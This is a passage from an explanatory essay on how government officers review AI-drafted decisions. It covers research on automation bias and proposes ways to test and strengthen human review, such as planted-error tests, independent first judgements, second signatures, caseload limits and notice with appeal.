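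It also defines "wrong" narrowly. A score was wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, whether or not the child was really in danger. Most of the errors were small. The fault affected facts that staff could look up themselves, so it was easier to compensate for than, say, a model's poor weighting of correct facts.

Staff seem to have corrected some of those weightings as well. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that the tool alone would have made racially biased decisions, and that staff reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. Both findings can be true, because the first compares staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and the second compares staff decisions before and after the tool was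 introduced. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also cites a study in which staff knew little about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of working out its behaviour. Some of their alertness to its errors probably came from this distrust.

### Experiments with planted mistakes

Researchers running an experiment can decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Early studies of automation bias, mostly of pilots and other people who monitor machines, distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error means acting on a wrong recommendation, as the café's officer did. An omission error means failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The officer would make an omission error if the software passed an insurance certificate that really had expired and the officer then licensed the café.

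Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) extended this research to government decisions with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The result was the same in the second study, with 904 people, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

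These studies tested whether people trust a machine more than a person who gives the same advice. They are evidence against only that form of automation bias, though people often cite them as evidence against automation bias in general. If participants followed wrong advice from both sources equally often, the comparison would show no automation bias, but a licensing office whose officers did the same would still wrongly refuse applicants.

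The second study also found that participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An office with this problem could override recommendations at a reasonable rate and still correct mistakes mainly for applicants its officers already favour. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more careful.

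*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

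These were private-sector professionals, and a benefits officer with a legal duty to treat people equally might behave differently. But the officer would face the same difficulty, because discrimination is often invisible in a single file. The refusal of a woman's application can look reasonable until someone compares it with a hundred applications from men.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (April 2026) found much less overreliance in an experiment that compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice.

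The 9 per cent is 143 out of a sample of 1,592, so it appears to be a share of all trials, not just those with wrong advice. Without knowing how often the advice was wrong, we can't calculate how much of the wrong advice participants caught. The relative frequency of the two errors also depends on how many chances participants had to make each one. The experiment tested only commission errors, so it did not measure what people miss because the AI did not mention it. The participants were not caseworkers, and a cadet answering a few questions for researchers is in a different position from an officer reviewing the sixtieth file of the day.

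There is little good evidence about caseworkers who review a language model's draft, the group this research most needs to study. The Home Office's pilot of asylum summaries came close to providing it, but specialists removed the bad summaries first. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, find that high-stakes British public services lack robust evaluation of AI's effects, although a 2025 survey they cite reports that 95 per cent of UK councils use or are exploring generative AI. They interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists, several of whom said that council staff secretly use ChatGPT and enter sensitive case notes. One described well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month at a council. If an officer privately asks a chatbot what to do with an application and copies the answer into the file, the council has no record of the draft recommendation and cannot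 calculate how often officers override such advice.

### Why officers confirm wrong drafts

An officer with 80 files and a seven-hour day has 5.25 minutes per file, without breaks. If a proper check takes 12 minutes and reading only the draft takes two, the officer can properly check 26 files and has to confirm the other 54 after reading only the draft. A conscientious officer will try to check the 26 that need it most, but has to choose them by reading the drafts, and a confidently stated mistake like the café's expiry date does not appear to need checking.

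Field evidence suggests that officers accept recommendations partly because they lack the time to review them. Polish clerks mostly told researchers that they didn't have time to consider profiles in detail. Sanz Gallardo lists workload among the reasons Spanish police accept VioGén's scores, along with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. VioGén's risk levels also come with protection measures attached, so an officer who accepts the level has a plan ready. A badly designed screen also encourages officers to accept recommendations, because it makes overriding them take more effort.

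Rare errors are also harder to notice. If one draft in 100 is wrong, an officer with 80 files a day will see about four wrong drafts in a working week, among hundreds of correct ones. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which people looked for target objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Reading certificates is a different task, but officers probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

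Better software may therefore make officers worse at catching its mistakes, but fewer mistakes may still get through. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and officers catch 90 per cent of them, ten mistakes remain. If the software improves until only ten drafts are wrong and the catch rate drops to 60 per cent, four remain. Applicants as a group are better off, although an applicant whose draft is wrong is less likely to have the mistake caught.

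A well-written draft can discourage checking too. In several experiments that Green reviews (discussed below), explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more even when it was wrong, and in one of them the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Allegheny's tool gave only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the underlying data might have helped staff find the fault, or might have satisfied them enough that they stopped opening the original records. A language model's fluent reasons make the second outcome more likely. But a label without any explanation can also sway officers. Sanz Gallardo argues that "low risk" reduces a complicated situation to an apparently precise result, which officers then trust over their own judgement.

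Polish clerks also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. But fear of blame can also lead officials to override the software. An official who expects criticism for releasing a dangerous person may reject a recommendation to release. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on whether officers have to answer for their confirmations as well as their overrides.

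### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight, including 23 passed or proposed laws. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight works. Green argues that most of the evidence suggests it does not, and that the policies do harm by making poor software seem safe to adopt.

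Some evidence shows that people accept automated recommendations too often. Police in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them to be correct three times as often as they were. This automation bias can persist even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output.

In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. They often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Their discretion made decisions less consistent and more biased, so frequent overrides don't necessarily show that human review is working well. Green concludes that a government that distrusts software enough to want many overrides should improve it or stop using it.

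His second complaint is that oversight rules let agencies and suppliers praise an algorithm for outperforming people, then point to human review when somebody criticises it. Austria's employment service, for example, advertised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected. Blame for mistakes then moves from the managers who chose the system to the frontline staff who use it, much as Elish describes.

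Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than removing the human and letting the software decide. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human review works. It would then have to let the public examine that justification, and could use the system only after a democratic body approved it.

There is a strong case against laws that require a reviewer but never check what the reviewer achieves, and a weaker one for the general claim that people cannot catch mistakes. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many errors, but treats them as an exception to a large body of research. Much of that research involves predictions, such as whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, and nobody can look up the answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish these from diagnostic tasks, where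 a person can in principle establish the truth. For example, an officer who doubts the café's expiry date can check the certificate within seconds. Government decisions often involve both kinds of task, and a reviewer who is useless at one may be very good at the other.

### When a reviewer makes an accurate system worse

Whether review reduces the number of wrong decisions depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct drafts that officers overturn. Assuming that every decision is either to grant or to refuse, review helps only if

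*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of all drafts that officers correct, and the right side is the share they spoil. The first licensing office above narrowly passes this test. Its officers correct six refusals and spoil 3.6, so wrong decisions fall from 20 to 17.6. At the second office, they fall from ten to fewer than two.

Accurate software makes it much harder for human review to reduce errors. If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and officers catch half of them, they can overturn up to about 5.6 per cent of the correct drafts before they add more errors than they remove. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. In 1,000 of those drafts, an officer would correct five, so wrongly overturning six others would leave more errors than sending every draft out unread.

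Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person tended to help where people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone did better. Today's models are considerably more capable than those in most of these experiments, so there are probably more tasks now where a reviewer adds errors.

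This is a serious objection to reviewing everything, but it assumes that wrong refusals and wrong grants are equally bad. A wrong refusal that takes away a family's only income does far more harm than one extra month of benefit paid by mistake. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong grant, and all the drafts are refusals, officers can reasonably overturn up to five correct refusals for each wrong one they overturn. For a pilot's licence, a wrong grant is worse than a wrong refusal.

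Whether review helps also depends on what the reviewer knows that the software doesn't. Allegheny's staff had heard the call and could open records that the tool had read wrongly. In the county's figures, social workers accepted 18 per cent of investigated families for services before the tool arrived and 21 per cent afterwards, while staff investigated around 45 per cent of calls in both periods. This before-and-after comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that staff were slightly better at choosing which calls to investigate with the tool than without it. Relying on the tool alone would have been risky, because it misread some records. An officer who sees only the extracted data and a paragraph of reasons has no extra knowledge to contribute, and may make decisions less accurate than the software's.

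Most government offices don't know *e*, *c* or *f*, so nobody can say which side of the test they are on. The café's council could find out by giving its officers old files with known answers, including some with deliberately wrong drafts. If the officers had only a minute for each file, as the supervisor demanded, they might well catch very few of the wrong drafts.

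## Which changes make the officer's check stronger

The café's council could test its officers by mixing old files into their ordinary work. This would give a more realistic catch rate than an announced test, because people usually check more carefully when they know they are being tested. The council could then judge other changes, such as a new screen or a smaller caseload, by whether they help officers catch more wrong drafts without overturning many more correct ones.

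### Testing with planted errors

In a planted-error test, reviewers receive *n* drafts that the council knows to be wrong. The share they catch estimates the catch rate *c*, with a standard error of

√(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*)

If officers catch 30 of 100 planted drafts, the 95 per cent interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 21 to 39 per cent. Managers can conclude that the office misses most errors, but they could not tell from a test of this size whether a new screen had raised the rate from 30 to 35 per cent. Narrowing the interval to five points either side takes about 320 planted drafts. If a single officer catches six out of 20, the interval runs from 10 to 50 per cent, so managers should not rank or discipline individuals on such a small test.

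The test also needs correct drafts. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that an officer who rejected everything would otherwise seem to have perfect detection. They use a standard measure that combines both rates:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the officer overturns, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. An officer who catches 30 per cent of wrong drafts and overturns 2 per cent of correct ones scores about 1.5. A colleague who catches 60 per cent but overturns 20 per cent scores about 1.1. The colleague catches twice as many wrong drafts, but mostly by being more willing to overturn any draft.

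A planted-error test measures only how well officers catch the kinds of error that were planted. If the council plants misread dates, it does not learn whether officers would notice an outdated rule.

Many airports already use this method. Software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags and gives screeners feedback on their answers (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Planted errors may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in only one display in ten. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making the target seem more common, and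 that they helped only when the planted targets closely resembled the real ones.

A planted error must never reach an applicant, which requires several precautions:

- Use invented cases, or copies of closed ones without the personal details. Never alter the draft for a live application.
- Give each test case a hidden mark, and block letters, payments and licence records for any case that carries it. Try out the block before the first test.
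- Use contact details that belong to nobody, in case the block fails.
- Tell officers that tests take place, and reveal each planted error as soon as they have made their decision.
- Have someone outside the team account for every test case at the end of each day, and stop the test if one is missing.
- Keep test cases out of workload targets, official statistics and the data used to improve the software.

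The main cost is staff time. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, 100 wrong drafts and 100 correct ones take 40 hours.

### A first judgement before the draft appears

Under this design, the officer reads the application and records a provisional decision before seeing the draft. This is meant to help an officer who would otherwise read "expired on 1 March" in the draft, find that date on the certificate and stop looking.

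*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 150 people in Spain judged cases better before or after seeing an AI's assessment. Each participant read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66 per cent got it right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged it afterwards.

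The advantage largely disappeared when the people who judged first saw the AI's wrong answer and had to confirm or change their own. Only 43 per cent gave the right answer, against 34 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten adopted the AI's answer, while 32 settled on "medium". In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, seeing the wrong answer also removed the benefit of judging first. The participants were not officials, and a licensing officer has no "medium" option, so the results may not apply exactly to officers. But they suggest that an office should keep the officer's first judgement and not let the officer quietly revise it. Agudo and colleagues propose using the AI as a second opinion and having a third party resolve disagreements.

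Other studies of designs that make people think before they accept advice have had mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential experiment, tested three such designs on 199 people who had to replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but they were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Users often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In a test cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), three such designs did not reduce the AI's influence on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which such designs made automation bias worse.

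Officers who judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation can also be falsely reassured when it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted and accepted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If an officer and the software misread a certificate in the same way, the officer will probably be more confident in the mistake.

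This removes most of the time saving, because the officer has to do the whole job before getting any help. A quicker version would ask for only one fact. Before showing the café's draft, the screen could display the certificate and ask when the insurance ends. If the officer typed 28 February 2027, the software could point out that its own date was different, so nobody would have to notice the conflict unaided. This works for dates and amounts but would do little for a decision about whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth.

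Deciding without a draft also keeps officers in practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study could not rule out other causes, such as different patients. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails, because staff no longer practise. With a weaker checker, the rate falls only from 86.8 to 75 per cent. American nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status. A licensing office could require much less of its officers, such as deciding a few files a week without a draft.

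### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

The café's screen makes officers explain an override but not a confirmation. The EDPS likewise suggests that operators may need to explain why they reject an output. Requiring a reason for both choices would reduce that imbalance and give supervisors an explanation to examine when an officer confirms a wrong draft.

The closest evidence comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on workers' concern for their image. Workers relied less on AI recommendations when their choices were public. The drop was equivalent to randomly overruling 14 per cent of the recommendations they accepted. Requiring officers to put their names to written reasons might have a similar effect, but relying less on AI helps only if the recommendations they reject are the wrong ones.

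If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, an officer with 60 files a day loses half an hour. Many officers will also paste in "I agree with the draft" or let a language model write the reason for them. Faking a reason is harder when the form requires the document, the page and the exact words the officer relied on. In the café's case, the officer would have had to copy the line showing when the cover ends.

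### Evidence without a proposed outcome

The software can also find the relevant evidence and leave the conclusion to the officer. In the café's case, it would show a picture of the dates on the certificate beside the council's rule, without the words "Suggest Reject". It might add a question, such as whether the cover lasts until 30 September. The officer could then see the evidence without opening a link and decide without a proposed answer to react to.

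Making the evidence easy to check seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicting incomes or reoffending followed fewer wrong recommendations when an algorithm chose which parts of a language model's analysis to show them. Holding back part of the explanation is less promising. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, where people found the shortest route through a network or corrected spelling, partial explanations worked better than none, but full explanations worked better still. These experiments kept the AI's proposed answer on the screen, so they provide more support for showing better evidence than for removing the proposal.

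The design depends on what the software shows. If it displayed only "Expiry date: 1 March 2026", the officer would refuse the café without any prompting. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a Center for Democracy and Technology report on public benefits, recommends that staff have access to the applicant's raw data as well as the system's interpretation of it. This makes the decision slower, and a selection of evidence can still mislead by leaving something out, as the Home Office's summaries can.

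### A second reviewer for refusals

A second officer may catch what a tired or careless colleague missed. If two officers each independently catch 30 per cent of wrong drafts, together they catch 51 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). The real figure will be lower if both read the same misleading sentence first. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review makes the two checks more independent, particularly if the second officer does not see the draft either.

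The evidence for double checking is inconclusive. Becker and colleagues report that it helped people notice rare targets in some experiments but not in others, and they warn that it may be too expensive in practice. It could backfire if each officer relies on the other to be careful.

Some offices require a second person's approval in the wrong cases. In Catalonia, officials agree 96.8 per cent of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to Agudo and colleagues, when an official changes the estimate, a different person has to approve the result. An official who agrees with a wrong estimate faces no such check. For a licensing office, it makes more sense to require a second signature on refusals, whether or not the officer followed the AI's draft.

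If 200 of 1,000 applications end in a proposed refusal, a second 12-minute check of each takes 40 hours. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Sending the second officer only uncertain cases would miss confident mistakes like the café's, so checking a random sample of refusals would be a better way to save time. A second signature also makes refusing more work than approving, so some officers may approve weak applications to avoid the extra work.

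### Caseload limits

None of these designs works if the officer has a minute per file. At 12 minutes per check, an office that receives 80 files a day needs more than two officers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and tracking the queue's length. It is a warning sign if review times shrink while the queue never grows.

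Staff behaviour in earlier systems suggests that workload and management pressure are linked. The EDPS reports that some Polish job centre managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Robodebt, many employees processed debt notices without a proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. This is evidence that pressure weakens review, but it does not show how much a lower caseload would raise the share of errors officers catch.

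A timer that locks the "Confirm" button for two minutes is easy to add but probably wouldn't strengthen the check much, because the officer can spend the time on other work. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staffing to grow with the number of AI decisions, and they oppose incentives for speed. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming a positive decision when they cannot review cases in time. That would shift the consequences of understaffing from applicants to the agency, which can hire more people. The presumption suits benefit payments much better than pilot's licences. Without it, a strict caseload limit can leave applicants waiting for months, and a late approval may be of little use to a café that needs its tables in June.

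### Software that never proposes refusal

Under this design, the software can recommend approval or send the case to an officer, but it cannot suggest "Reject". The misread date would still have prevented a quick approval of the café's application, but the officer would have opened it without first reading the software's mistaken conclusion that the insurance had expired.

This design suits decisions where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, such as decisions on benefits, but not those where a wrong approval is more dangerous, such as licences to store explosives. An authority can spread the cost of wrongly paid benefits over thousands of cases and sometimes recover the money, while a family refused by mistake bears the whole loss. Canadian and Australian immigration authorities have both explored automating only "neutral" or "positive" decisions, according to the think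 tank Chatham House, partly because people have less reason to seek legal review of those decisions.

Applicants who are wrongly approved rarely complain, so these mistakes can go unnoticed for years. To find them, the authority has to check a random sample of approvals.

Applicants left in the queue wait longer, and the officer may suspect something is wrong with a case the software did not clear. Chatham House warns that sorting and prioritising can themselves harm asylum applicants. It notes that Britain stopped using an algorithm for immigration triage after legal action, although the government denied the tool was biased.

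Ranking households for review can also amount to refusing some of them, because those ranked too low get no aid if the money runs out. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software for humanitarian aid that ranks households for human review and "may not reject anyone on its own". The software has not yet been trained on real data. Nowak also describes an existing programme in Togo that used mobile phone records to rank households, aiming to reach the poorest 29 per cent, but missed 53 per cent of the eligible ones.

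An authority can reduce these harms by setting a deadline for every queued case and comparing waiting times between groups of applicants. It can also add approvable cases to the queue so that officers expect fewer refusals. Suppose the software would approve 700 of 1,000 applications and send the other 300 to officers, who would rightly refuse 100. Officers will learn to expect a refusal in one case out of three. If the authority adds a random, unlabelled 300 of the approvable cases to the queue, that falls to one in six. The officers' decisions on those 300 also provide the random check on approvals that the authority needs anyway. At 12 minutes each, the extra reviews take 60 hours.

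### What Oregon and European regulators ask for

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation*, published on 16 June 2026, requires agencies to set out what staff must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Logging reviews and auditing the log are optional. In many cases an existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, is enough. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly: "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that."

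This is sensible for an internal memo, and it avoids paperwork that nobody reads. But a signature would not show whether the café's officer opened the certificate, and an officer who trusts the software can sincerely accept responsibility for a mistake. The rules also say that checking a sample may be enough for repetitive work such as turning scanned documents into text, which is almost exactly the stage where the café's error arose. Oregon does require reviewers to verify critical facts such as dates. It also requires more detailed safeguards for higher-risk uses, and refusing someone a licence should count as one, but it leaves agencies to decide what those safeguards are.

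The EDPS, like Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, focuses more on how people behave. Both discuss having staff judge a case before they see the AI's output, and both want reviewers to have enough time. The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of how much staff depend on the system, and cites the airport tests as a way to keep reviewers alert. It is also warier of sampling than Oregon is, because the harm may happen before anyone reviews the decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want senior staff to investigate if overrides suddenly drop. These recommendations are more demanding than Oregon's rules, but Oregon's rules are part of a state policy.

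None of the three sets a minimum share of wrong drafts that officers must catch. An agency could therefore follow all of this advice without ever testing whether its officers notice wrong drafts.

### Notice and a fresh appeal

The applicant often knows more about the case than anyone in the office, and checks the decision for free. To benefit from this, the authority has to tell the applicant that it used software and what the software found. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) say in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that a notice should let people understand how the authority reached the decision and what they must present to contest it. The café's notice could read, "Our software read your insurance as ending on 1 March 2026," and should include a picture of that part of the certificate. If the council sent this notice a week before refusing,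 the owner could correct the date before losing any trade.

Some applicants need to raise a point that the form had no field for. Landau and colleagues argue that people with a right to contest a decision must be able to present relevant factors that the automated process left out. They also want the system to reproduce the original result when someone challenges it, and appeal staff to be specially trained in the risks of automated systems.

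The person who hears the appeal should decide it from the application, the evidence and the applicant's objection before seeing the draft or the first officer's reasons. Otherwise, the second officer starts from "Suggest Reject", as the first one did, and also knows that a colleague agreed with it. The office should also hold back the refusal letter, which can cause the same problem if it repeats the draft's wording. Afterwards, comparing the new decision with the draft can help the office find out what went wrong. This approach requires a full second decision, but only for people who appeal.

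Many people will not appeal a wrong refusal. Landau and colleagues note that low-income people find it especially hard to contest decisions, because appeals take paperwork, time off work and often a lawyer. If an office issues 14 wrong refusals and only a third of those applicants appeal, at least nine of the refusals stand. Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring the number of challenges, since a high rate may point to a fault in the system. A low rate is harder to interpret, because people may have given up. The office can check whether it is missing errors by reopening a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.
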